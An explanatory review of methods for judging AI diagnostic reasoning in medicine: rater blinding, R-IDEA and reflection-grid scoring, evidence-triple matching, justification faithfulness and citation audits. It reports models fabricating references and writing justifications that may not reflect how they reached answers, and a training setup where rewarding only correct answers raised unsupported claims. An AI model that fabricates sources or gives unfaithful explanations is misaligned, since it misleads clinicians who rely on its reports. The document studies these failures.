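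To see how large this effect could be, suppose every rater takes half a point off any text they believe an AI wrote, and is mistaken about 74% of the pairs. The experts then lose an average of 0.37 points and CaBot loses 0.13, so CaBot's lead grows by 0.24 points on a five-point scale even though its discussions are no better. Raters impressed by AI would shrink the lead instead. Nobody can tell from the guesses alone whether these physicians favored or penalized text they believed an AI wrote.

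The physicians' preferences could also have influenced their guesses. A physician might first have decided that one discussion was better, then assumed that a colleague had written it. The remark about verbosity fits this explanation well. In that case, the low score for guessing is mostly a by-product of the preference for CaBot, and counting the two results as separate successes for the system would be a mistake.

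Researchers could partly separate these explanations by comparing CaBot's lead in the pairs that physicians labelled correctly with its lead in the rest. If the lead disappeared whenever a rater knew which text was CaBot's, prejudice or reverse inference would be the likely cause. But this study has only about eight correctly labelled pairs, which is too few to settle the question.

### When raters can answer "can't tell"

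In the emergency department experiment that Li liked best, two attending physicians scored lists of diagnoses from o1, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) and two other attendings. They also guessed whether each list came from a human or an AI, and they could answer "can't tell". Brodeur and colleagues report that one rater identified 15.2% of the sources correctly and the other 3.1%.

These raters mostly declined to guess, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 26% in the CaBot study, even though they look worse.

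| Raters | Right | Wrong | Can't tell | Right when they did guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBot study, five physicians | 26% | About 74% | One case | 26% |
| Emergency department, first physician | 15.2% | 1.2% | 83.6% | 93% |
| Emergency department, second physician | 3.1% | 2.5% | 94.4% | 55% |

Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful, and it clearly was for the second physician, who guessed the source of only about 50 of the 912 lists and did little better than chance. But the first physician guessed about 150 times and was right about 139 times, which is far too often to be luck. Something in those lists, perhaps the wording or the abbreviations, revealed their source. The first physician was similarly accurate in an earlier version of the paper, which had 79 patients instead of 76, and was right about 90% of the time when willing to guess.

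The blinding failed for a minority of lists, but it protected the scores much better than the blinding in the CaBot study did. If the physicians answered "can't tell" honestly, a belief about the source could have influenced at most 16% of the first physician's scores and 6% of the second's, compared with nearly all of the scores in the CaBot study.

Much of this difference must come from the material. A list of up to five diagnoses has almost no style, so raters have little to help them guess who wrote it. A discussion several pages long has a voice, a structure and a set of references, and physicians who read one can hardly avoid imagining its author. The scoring tasks also differed. The emergency department raters gave Bond scores, which leave much less room for a rater's prejudice against AI than deciding whether a discussion is engaging enough for a 4.

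The option to decline is still useful for long texts. When raters must choose between human and AI, one with a faint hunch gives the same answer as one who is certain. Asking how confident they were would distinguish the two, and would show whether the CaBot raters were confident in their wrong answers or only leaning toward them.

### The preference for CaBot

A small group of internists, reading without labels, preferred CaBot's discussions to the journal's published expert discussions on all four qualities. These results clearly favor CaBot, but the agreement across the four qualities is less impressive than it sounds, because a physician who likes a text overall is likely to score it well on everything.

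More accurate diagnoses probably don't explain the preference. Buckley and colleagues compared the discussant's diagnosis with the confirmed one in 5,673 conferences published since 1923. In the 2000s and 2010s, the discussants were right in 86% of cases and o3 in 87%. The gap was wide only in some older cases, such as those from the 1940s, when discussants were right in 62% and o3 in 74%. If the rated cases were anything like recent ones, the physicians were mostly choosing between two discussions that named the right disease, and the scores reflect how each discussion reached the diagnosis and how well it read.

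The size of the preference is much less certain, as is whether other physicians would share it. With 22 pairs, one side has to win at least 17 for a simple count of wins to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a true preference of 60 to 40 would usually go undetected. Having only four raters is a bigger limitation than having only 22 pairs, because one enthusiastic rater could have supplied a quarter or more of the scores. Only four cases had two ratings, too few to show whether another physician would score the same text similarly.

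The two kinds of text were also produced differently. The expert's printed discussion is an edited talk, so it may keep the order in which the speaker chose to reveal things, or spend a paragraph on a point that mattered to that audience. CaBot generated its text for readers, and its developers had tuned it for exactly this format. A reader who prefers CaBot's text may therefore be responding to clear expository writing, which helps a learner but doesn't mean the argument about the patient is better.

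Editing could also have helped the experts by removing slips they made while speaking. Nobody knows which effect is larger. To find out, researchers could ask discussants to write a new discussion for readers, at the same length as CaBot's. They could also have an editor rewrite both texts in the same style without changing the arguments, although a good editor could easily repair a weak argument in the process.

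Like o1-preview, o3 may have seen some of the published cases in training. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases, so memorised diagnoses are probably not a serious problem. That check does not rule out memorised discussions, however. If o3's training data included an expert's discussion of a case, o3 might reproduce the best parts of the argument in clearer prose, and raters would then be comparing the expert's discussion with an improved version of itself. The best test would use conferences that the journal had not yet published when the model's training ended.

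Finally, the raters were all internists, while conference cases span many specialties. Buckley and colleagues say they would like specialists to take part in future, which could change the result in either direction. An internist reading about a rare skin lymphoma may enjoy a fluent discussion and miss an error that a dermatologist would notice immediately, or may be put off by an expert's dense paragraph that a dermatologist would recognise as decisive.

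## Rating the written justification

The physicians who compared CaBot with the journal's discussants gave each justification a single score from 1 to 5. A reader cannot tell from a 4 whether the discussant ignored an alternative, summarised the case carelessly or gave weak reasons for the leading diagnosis. Some scoring methods avoid this by marking the parts of the argument separately. One is R-IDEA, a 10-point scale that physicians in New York designed for trainee doctors' notes and researchers have since applied to AI.

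### R-IDEA, item by item

R-IDEA is a revision of IDEA, a tool for marking the admission notes that medical students write about new patients. IDEA stands for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning and alternatives. Raters using the original tool scored each of these on a three-point scale, with no description of what a note had to contain to earn each point, and R-IDEA added those descriptions.

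| Item | Points | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | A concise statement of who the patient is, the main risks, how the illness developed and the pattern of findings |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Specific diseases in an explicit order |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | Findings from this patient that support it |
| Alternatives explained | 0–2 | Reasoning about the other diseases on the list |

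Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) reduced the differential diagnosis item to a rule that software could apply in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*. A note scores 0 if it lists fewer than two specific diseases, 2 if it lists at least two and indicates which is more likely, and 1 otherwise. A category such as "a cardiac cause" does not count as a specific disease, and the score does not depend on which diseases the note lists.

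Suppose three doctors each write a short assessment of the 61-year-old woman with relapsing fever and a new murmur. The first writes:

"61-year-old woman with fever and breathlessness. Could be pneumonia, endocarditis or a pulmonary embolism. Will take blood cultures and order an echocardiogram."

The second writes:

"A 61-year-old woman has had relapsing fever for three weeks, with worsening breathlessness and a new murmur. Infective endocarditis is most likely, because it explains the murmur, the dark lines under her nails and the blood in her urine. Pneumonia is less likely, since it would not cause a murmur and her fever came back after antibiotics. Pulmonary embolism is least likely, given three weeks of fever and no leg swelling."

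The third opens with the same summary as the second and continues:

"Pulmonary embolism is most likely, because she flew recently, she is breathless, and the blood in her urine shows that the clot in her lungs has moved on to her kidneys. Endocarditis is less likely, as she has no known valve disease. Pneumonia is least likely, since it would not cause a murmur."

A rater who looked only at whether the reasoning was on the page might score them like this:

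| Item | First doctor | Second doctor | Third doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternatives explained (0–2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The first doctor ordered the right tests and may have had all of the second doctor's reasons in mind, but unwritten reasons earn no credit on R-IDEA. The third doctor ranks the wrong disease first and makes a false claim about the urine, because a clot lodged in the lungs does not travel on to the kidneys. The third assessment still has every part the scale requires.

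R-IDEA's developers had the assessment section of each note but not the patient's full chart, so they rated whether the note demonstrated reasoning and did not check whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected a supervisor who knew the patient to judge both. Researchers who use R-IDEA to compare AI with physicians often report only the total score, which does not measure accuracy.

### What the development study found

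Four physicians wrote the descriptions over three rounds, in which they marked 90 notes and discussed their disagreements. They then scored 252 admission notes by 30 residents and specialist trainees. The average score was 5.75 out of 10.

Three of the physicians scored the same 50 notes. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.84. It had been 0.55 in the first round, when the panel was still using the original IDEA tool. But that round covered only 15 notes, and the 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from −0.08 to 0.84, so it is unclear how much the new descriptions helped. The raters had also spent three rounds resolving their disagreements, which would have improved their agreement under almost any scale.

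The notes earned 84% of the available points for the summary, 50% for the differential, 44% for explaining the leading diagnosis and only 25% for explaining the alternatives. The summary accounted for more than half of the average total score.

The panel set the cut-off for high-quality reasoning at a total of 6, and 53% of the notes reached it. A note can reach 6 with 4 points for the summary and 2 for a ranked list, without giving any reason for the ranking. The cut-off was also partly a judgement about trainees. Each panel member named the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the panel combined these with the actual scores, so a different set of notes could have produced a different cut-off.

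Cronbach's alpha approaches 1 when notes that do well on one item also do well on the others. It was 0.53 for all four items and 0.69 without the summary. The summary thus seems to measure a partly separate skill, which is why the developers gave it so much weight. It also means that two notes with a total of 7 may have little in common.

Unlike R-IDEA, the 14-point CRANAPL rubric gives a point for admitting uncertainty. In *Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists*, Kotwal, Klimpl and colleagues (2019) developed CRANAPL for fully qualified hospital doctors, and about half of the notes in their study earned this point. Longer notes tended to score higher on CRANAPL, but the association disappeared once they adjusted for the hospital and the admission diagnosis.

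### The NEJM Healer experiment

NEJM Healer is a set of virtual patients for teaching clinical reasoning. Each case has four stages: the first complaint, further questions, the physical examination and the test results. A writer who gives an assessment at every stage of 20 cases produces 80 responses.

Stephanie Cabral and colleagues first used these cases to compare GPT-4 with 21 attendings and 18 residents, as HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) and MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reported. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview. The table combines the two studies.

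| Writer | Perfect R-IDEA scores | Median score | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (98%) | 10 | Not counted |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) | 10 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 (35%) | 9 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 (22%) | 8 | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores of the three groups but by far the fewest responses with incorrect reasoning, so R-IDEA scores alone did not show which group made the fewest errors. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024) reports that GPT-4, which had higher scores than the residents, was "just plain wrong" significantly more often. The residents may have written fewer reasons, which would have given them fewer chances to make mistakes and to earn points.

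Brodeur and colleagues did not count incorrect reasoning for o1-preview. The model's 78 perfect scores are therefore strong evidence that it writes complete arguments, but much weaker evidence that those arguments are right.

The result also shows a ceiling effect, meaning that so many responses reached the maximum score that the scale can no longer separate the good from the very good. The 78 responses probably differ in quality, and a later model that reasoned far better than o1-preview could add only two perfect scores. The developers built the scale to sort trainees' notes, which averaged 5.75, and GPT-4 was already scoring at the top of it in 2023.

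Counting only perfect scores makes the physicians look further behind than they were. The attendings' median was one point below the maximum, but a response that loses one point counts the same as one that scores 3.

As in the Grey Matters experiment, Brodeur and colleagues collected new ratings only for o1-preview's responses and took the other scores from the earlier study. The two physicians who rated the responses had not co-written the earlier study. If they were slightly more willing to give a 10 than the earlier raters, many 9s would have become perfect scores. That could explain some of the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4, though probably not all 31 responses.

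o1-preview's instructions helped too. The prompt asked for a problem representation, a ranked differential and a justification, which is close to a list of the R-IDEA items. A resident writing up a patient at two in the morning has no such prompt. Residents in the simulated cases had a median of 8, well above the average for the ordinary hospital notes in the development study. The hospitals and raters differed, but a doctor who knows that somebody wants to see the reasoning will probably write more of it down.

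### High scores for models' thinking

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues applied an adapted R-IDEA to newer models and a harder task in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). They wrote 20 blood cancer cases, each in three rounds. In each round, the model saw only the opening details and had to request further information one item at a time before committing to a diagnosis and treatment.

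Full thinking traces (the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer) were available for 17 of the 32 models in the study. Across 1,008 traces, the average R-IDEA score was 8.22, and 91% scored 6 or more.

A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, gave these scores. One of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50, but the article does not report how often that researcher agreed with the model. It reports good agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.80) between a specialist and a different automated grader, but that grader marked the diagnoses and treatments, so the result is not evidence that the R-IDEA scores are reliable. Two of the three models with the highest averages were also from Anthropic, so an independent check by physicians would have been particularly useful.

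If the scores are roughly right, an argument can be much stronger in form than in content. The traces earned 89% of the available points on R-IDEA's differential item, but the models' differentials averaged 43.6% when the other grader compared them with lists written by specialists. The second figure covers all 32 models, but the gap is too wide for the choice of models to explain. A model can easily produce a ranked list of specific diseases, which is what R-IDEA rewards, and still leave out diseases that a blood specialist would consider.

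Between the first round and the last, the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 49% to 42%, while most models' R-IDEA scores rose slightly and their traces got longer. The last round required a more precise diagnosis, which explains at least part of the fall.

Braitsch and colleagues write in their abstract that the reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy", which overstates their result. Models with higher average R-IDEA scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 17 models, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.82, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. The researchers single out GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose reasoning looked excellent, with an average R-IDEA score of 8.90, but whose accuracy was below the median at 56.4%. The average accuracy of all 32 models was 56.3%, so its accuracy was ordinary.

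This correlation is between models' averages, so it cannot show whether a better-scoring argument from the same model is more likely to end in the right diagnosis. A physician reading a single discussion would want to know that.

Many of the high-scoring traces may have been sound given the information the models had, though such reasoning can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. In the last round, the models obtained only about a quarter of the available information and often missed the genetic results that would have settled the diagnosis. The Claude grader also checked for errors such as settling on a diagnosis too early, judging each trace by the information the model had at the time, and found errors in only 8.8% of traces.

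### The structured-reflection grid

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that checks the content of each reason. It adapts structured reflection, an exercise teachers use to improve reasoning, in which a doctor fills in a grid with the possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. Goh and colleagues scored the completed grid.

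Each participant named three diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Part of a grid for the invented case might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infective endocarditis | New murmur, relapsing fever, dark lines under the nails | No known valve disease | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
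| Pneumonia | Cough, fever, shadows on the X-ray | (blank) | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Recent long flight, blood in the urine | No leg swelling, three weeks of fever | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |

A plausible diagnosis earns 1 point. Each set of findings earns 2 points if it is completely correct, 1 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The third doctor would lose a point here for the false claim about the urine, which did not lower their R-IDEA score. A participant who left out the findings against pneumonia would also lose a point, even if they went on to choose endocarditis.

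The final diagnosis adds 2 points if it is the best answer and 1 if it is only plausible, so a participant who chose pneumonia would lose one point out of more than 15. Goh and colleagues also decided to give credit for correct findings for and against a disease that does not belong on the list, although the disease itself earns nothing. The grid comes much closer than top-1 accuracy to Castleman's view that a discussant's analysis matters more than the name of the disease.

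Goh and colleagues used the grid in a randomised trial with 50 physicians, half of whom could consult GPT-4. The trial used six unreleased cases from a landmark 1994 study of diagnostic programs, and o1-preview was later tested on the same cases.

| Who filled in the grid | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |
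| o1-preview alone | 97% |

Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources (2 to 30). That lead is better evidence than o1-preview's because the raters marked GPT-4's grids alongside the physicians' without knowing which were which.

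The trial did not establish why physicians who could use GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 did alone. They may have prompted it ineffectively or held on to their own first idea, but the answer form could also explain the gap. Blank boxes score zero, and a physician with an hour for up to six cases may not bother to write down an obvious objection to an unlikely disease. GPT-4 fills every box because it isn't short of time. If that explains much of the difference, GPT-4's 92% reflects thoroughness as well as better judgement.

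o1-preview scored an estimated 4.4 points more than GPT-4, with an interval from −19.0 to 27.7. Six cases cannot show whether it reasoned any better, especially with both models so close to the maximum.

The grid also has no box for recording how much each finding matters. A participant could get full marks for correctly listing the X-ray shadows and the murmur without noticing that the murmur is much more useful than the shadows for telling endocarditis from pneumonia.

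### Matching pieces of evidence

A reflection grid requires participants to fill in a form and physicians to mark the grid by hand. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the CaBot paper, describes a method that uses published discussions as the answer key. The method is one of ten tasks in CPC-Bench, the paper's collection of tests based on conference cases.

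Each argument becomes a triple of a diagnosis, a piece of evidence and a direction. "The new murmur supports endocarditis" becomes (endocarditis, new murmur, confirms), and "her legs are not swollen, so a clot is less likely" becomes (pulmonary embolism, no leg swelling, disconfirms). The triples in the answer key come from the expert's published discussion. The model under test reads the case presentation and lists ten diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A second language model then identifies which of the tested model's triples match the expert's. All three parts must match, so a model that cites the murmur as evidence for pneumonia gets no credit for mentioning it.

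Two formulas turn the matches into scores:

recall = matching triples ÷ all the expert's triples

precision = matching triples ÷ all the model's triples

If the expert's discussion of the invented case contains 8 triples and the model produces 12, 6 of them may match. Recall would then be 6 ÷ 8 = 75%, and precision would be 6 ÷ 12 = 50%. Wu and colleagues' reasoning recall resembles this recall formula. Adding precision penalizes a model that lists as many findings as possible, because each unmatched triple lowers the score.

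An unmatched triple may still be a sound argument. Suppose a physician reviews the model's six unmatched triples and finds that two are wrong, such as the claim that blood in the urine supports pulmonary embolism. The other four are sound points that the expert left out, such as three weeks of fever counting against a clot. Then 10 of the model's 12 arguments (83%) are sound, far more than its precision of 50% suggests.

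Experts often leave out sound arguments. A discussant has limited time and space, and is speaking to physicians who do not need to hear that a cough is compatible with pneumonia. Another expert given the same case would pick different points. The model also has to list ten diagnoses, so if the expert discussed only five, every argument about the other five counts as a miss, however good it is.

Some of the expert's arguments also support the wrong disease. In most conferences where the discussant missed the diagnosis, a model presumably earns credit under the key for repeating an unsuccessful argument but not for making a better one, so low recall on those cases could even be a good sign.

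Buckley and colleagues compared their automated graders with physicians' scores for diagnoses and test plans, and found good agreement. They describe no such check for matching triples, which is harder because a grader has to decide, for example, whether "fever despite treatment" is the same evidence as "fever returned after antibiotics". Their main results also pool the text tasks, giving CaBot 81% and o3 76%, so these scores don't show the quality of either system's written justifications.

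The triples would be most useful for guiding a human reader. A physician who sees that a model missed the expert's main argument against pneumonia can go straight to that part of the model's discussion. The physician can also check whether an unmatched argument is an error or an insight.

### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

R-IDEA, the reflection grid and the triples all assess the text. A justification can do well on all of them and still misreport how its author reached the diagnosis. Researchers call a justification faithful if its reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

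A justification is faithful if it gives the reasoning that produced the answer, even if that reasoning is wrong. Suppose a patient has endocarditis. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia because of the cough, and says so, gives a faithful justification for a wrong answer. A model may diagnose endocarditis because the presentation resembles a published case in its training data, then write a sound argument about the murmur. Its answer and argument are correct, but the justification is unfaithful because the argument did not produce the answer.

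Braitsch and colleagues link the high R-IDEA scores of inaccurate models to a gap between plausible and faithful reasoning. Their results show that the traces were often plausible and the diagnoses often wrong, but they do not show that the traces were unfaithful. A model that requested too little information and faithfully reported its reasoning from what it had would have produced the same pattern.

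A direct test requires changing the case and asking the model again. Researchers could delete the murmur from the invented case. If the model still ranked endocarditis first with the same confidence, its justification probably overstated the murmur's importance. They could also add a misleading hint, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects a clot, and, if the model changed its answer, check whether it mentioned the colleague.

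In CPC-Bench, removing the explicitly normal findings made the models slightly less accurate (by about 2 to 3% in the revised paper), so they evidently make some use of those findings. But Buckley and colleagues did not check whether the models' justifications had cited the findings whose removal changed the diagnosis.

CaBot also shows how easily developers can add signs of thinking to a finished text. It can present a case as a narrated slide show, and its developers told the model to include words like "uh" and "um" in the script. A physician who says "um" on stage is often working something out, but CaBot's script is complete before the narration starts. Its written discussions are also hard to check, because outsiders cannot compare them with o3's unreleased reasoning. Even the full reasoning trace would not be conclusive, since it is also generated text and may leave out what influenced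 the model.

*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, a 2024 study of GPT-4, took a more hopeful view, arguing that a model that imitates clinical reasoning gives physicians a way to judge whether its answer is likely to be correct. That is true where physicians can check the reasons. If one reason is that a murmur is new, a doctor can check the old notes, regardless of how the model produced that reason. The argument is much weaker when readers cannot check the reasons and trust the answer because the explanation sounds like a colleague's. Braitsch and colleagues cite a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which AI explanations could make health professionals rely on a model too much.

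Physicians' notes are also incomplete records of their thinking. In the hospital notes that Schaye and colleagues collected at New York University, the share earning full marks for the differential fell from 62% in 2020 and 2021 to 35% in the second half of 2023. At the University of Cincinnati, it rose from 39% to 48% over the same period. Residents in New York are unlikely to have become that much worse at diagnosis in two years. Changes in writing habits, patient mix or how strictly the raters marked seem more plausible. R-IDEA's developers similarly attributed the low scores on alternative diagnoses in their own study to trainees spending less time explaining them.

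Omissions like these make a physician's reasoning look worse than it was, while a tidy argument composed afterwards can make it look better. The cardiologist who recognised endocarditis within seconds may believe that the later argument against pneumonia guided the decision. A supervisor can ask a resident why they ranked pneumonia lower, and the answer may reveal something the note omitted. CaBot also answers follow-up questions, but its reply is more generated text and may be no more faithful than the discussion it explains.

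## Checking the citations

Readers can look up the papers a discussion cites, even though they can't see how the discussant arrived at the diagnosis. In the Dr. CaBot study, physicians gave each discussion one score from 1 to 5 for the quality and accuracy of its citations. That score combines at least six questions, and a reference can do well on some and badly on others.

### One reference, six questions

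Suppose a discussant explains why a negative blood culture would not rule out endocarditis in the 61-year-old woman with relapsing fever. The discussant states, "Antibiotics taken before blood is drawn turn cultures negative in about a third of patients with endocarditis, and the effect lasts up to two weeks." The discussant cites an invented paper, Harmon and Oduya's "Blood cultures after antibiotic treatment in endocarditis", and dates it 2011.

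| Question | How to check | Result for the invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for it in a database such as PubMed | Yes |
| Are its details right? | Compare the authors, title, journal, year and pages with the database record | The paper came out in 2001, not 2011 |
| Is it relevant? | Read the title and abstract | Yes |
| Does it support the exact claim? | Find the passage and compare it with each part of the sentence | It gives the figure of a third but nothing on how long the effect lasts |
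| Is it good, current evidence? | Look at the study's design, size, date and patients | It covers 60 patients at one hospital, more than 20 years ago |
| Did the discussant leave out contrary evidence? | Search the literature again | Two larger studies found a smaller effect, and the discussion cites neither |

Software can answer the first two questions in seconds, but the last needs an expert and a fresh search. "Citation support" here refers only to whether the source supports the exact claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, similarly separates whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It argues that citations, as usually displayed, often show only whether the source exists, and sometimes fail to show even that.

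### Looking up the reference

Most recent papers have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article online, and papers in PubMed also have a PubMed number. A reader can check a reference by looking up either identifier and comparing the record with what the author wrote.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, checked references this way in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They asked three language models for ten references on each of ten topics. Two specialists scored each reference without knowing which model had produced it. They gave 0 for an accurate reference, 1 for a small error such as a wrong page number, 2 for a serious error such as the wrong journal, and 3 for a paper that does not exist.

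A missing identifier was a warning sign. The models gave no identifier for 54% of the fabricated references, compared with 14% of the accurate ones. But three of the 85 fabricated references had working identifiers, so a reader who only clicked the link would have accepted them.

Working identifiers are even less reassuring when the user has demanded them. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told three models to give a PubMed number for every clinical claim about six rare nerve and muscle diseases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different numbers, of which about 94% belonged to real papers but only 15% to papers about neuromuscular disease. PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper. A doctor who looks one up may not notice that the article is about a different disease.

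### Why audits report such different error rates

Two other audits tested tools that doctors use. Lotan, Omar and colleagues examined OpenEvidence, which retrieves medical literature to answer clinical questions (*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, 2026). Bernstein, Bol and colleagues turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions and asked ChatGPT-5 to answer them with references (*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 2026).

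| Audit | Access to literature | References | Fabricated | Errors of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotan and colleagues | OpenEvidence retrieves papers | 4,979 | None confirmed | Three attribution errors |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 could search the web, but the researchers did not control when | 2,736 | 7.1% | 50.7% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Search switched off | 300 | 28.3% | 55.0% |

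Retrieval probably explains most of the difference in fabrication. A retrieval tool can copy a reference from a stored record, while a model working from memory has to reconstruct the title, authors and page numbers. Bernstein and colleagues found titles that blended two similar studies and PubMed numbers with a single wrong digit. Fabrication also varied by model: with search switched off, DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

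A model can also have a low fabrication rate because its citations are too vague to check. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. All 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were verifiable. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations were fabricated, but 34 named guidelines without enough detail to look them up.

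The prompt also affects the result. Seifi and Seyfi asked for exactly ten references per topic, all from 2020 or later, and told the models not to invent any. A model that could recall only six had to either list too few or invent the rest. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, no tool fabricated a reference when asked for up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, all after the 11th place. Someone writing a case discussion can stop citing when the evidence runs out, so the neurocritical care figures are a poor guide to how many invented papers a discussion would contain.

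The definition of an error matters just as much. Bernstein and colleagues counted a reference as correct only if seven details matched PubMed. The PubMed number was wrong in 37% of references, but a reader with the right title and journal could still find the paper. The researchers also counted studies missing from PubMed as fabricated, although some real papers are not in PubMed. The error rate for the same references is either 7% or 51%, depending on the definition.

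In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) call a claim a "fabrication" if it has no citation or its citation does not support it, so a claim that cites a real paper with correct details can still count. They trained a small medical model to search for evidence and answer questions. Rewarding it only for correct answers raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of unsupported claims from 16.5% to 31.8%, which the accuracy score alone would not have revealed. When they gave credit for a correct answer only if the cited evidence supported the explanation, that share fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%.

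None of the three audits in the table tested whether the references supported the claims. Bernstein and colleagues, who found that 49.3% of references were fully correct, therefore call this figure an upper bound on how reliable the citations are.

### Checking support claim by claim

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, an early automated method for testing whether sources support a model's statements. Several of the researchers behind MedCaseReasoning developed it. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page, and the model under test answers it and lists web addresses as sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements. The invented sentence about antibiotics would become two, one about the third of patients and one about the two weeks. Software downloads the text at each address, and GPT-4 compares every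 statement with every source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it.

The method gives two main scores:

statement-level support = statements with at least one supporting source ÷ all statements

response-level support = answers in which every statement has support ÷ all answers

In tests in early 2024, 99% of the links from GPT-4 with web search worked, but the sources supported only 69% of its statements, and only 54% of its answers were fully supported. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, covers seven models and reports that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence that a link can work even when the source doesn't support the claim.

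Many of the failures were missing citations. GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in more than a fifth of its answers. If those answers were of ordinary length, they could account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points of unsupported statements. A missing citation is less dangerous than a wrong one that looks right, because readers can see that it is missing.

Every statement had support in close to 80% of answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but in only about 30% of answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The forum questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources, so they resemble a difficult case more closely.

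SourceCheckup does not consider where each citation appears in an answer. A source cited at the end can count as support for a statement in the first line, even if the reference beside that statement does not support it. The method can also be too strict, because a statement fails if it takes two sources together to support it.

To test the automated judge, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict varies less than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors between 81% and 88% of the time, similar to the rate among the doctors themselves, so it was about as good a judge as another doctor would have been.

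### Requiring a quotation

A doctor who follows a citation to a 100-page guideline still has to find the relevant passage. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could spare doctors this search by attaching a word-for-word quotation to every claim. They gave 14 models 222 questions about preventing and treating heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections from four clinical guidelines.

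In the first stage of scoring, a language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. Software then checks that each has a citation and that the quoted words appear in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. Finally, another call to the language model classifies whether the quotation supports all, part or none of the claim, or contradicts it. The input to this call is only the question, the claim and its quotations, which is roughly what a doctor in a hurry would read.

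| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The best systems fully supported about 75% of their claims. Most models usually copied text accurately, but they often quoted too little of it. Of the 645 claims for which Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation, the quotation only partly supported 399 and did not support two. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

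The last column of the table shows each model's score after the researchers searched the guideline sections it had read for the missing evidence. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 37% to 85%, so its low original score mostly reflects how it chose quotations. It also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each quotation had more to support, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 on short sentences too. Most models improved when the researchers explicitly told them to quote evidence for every point.

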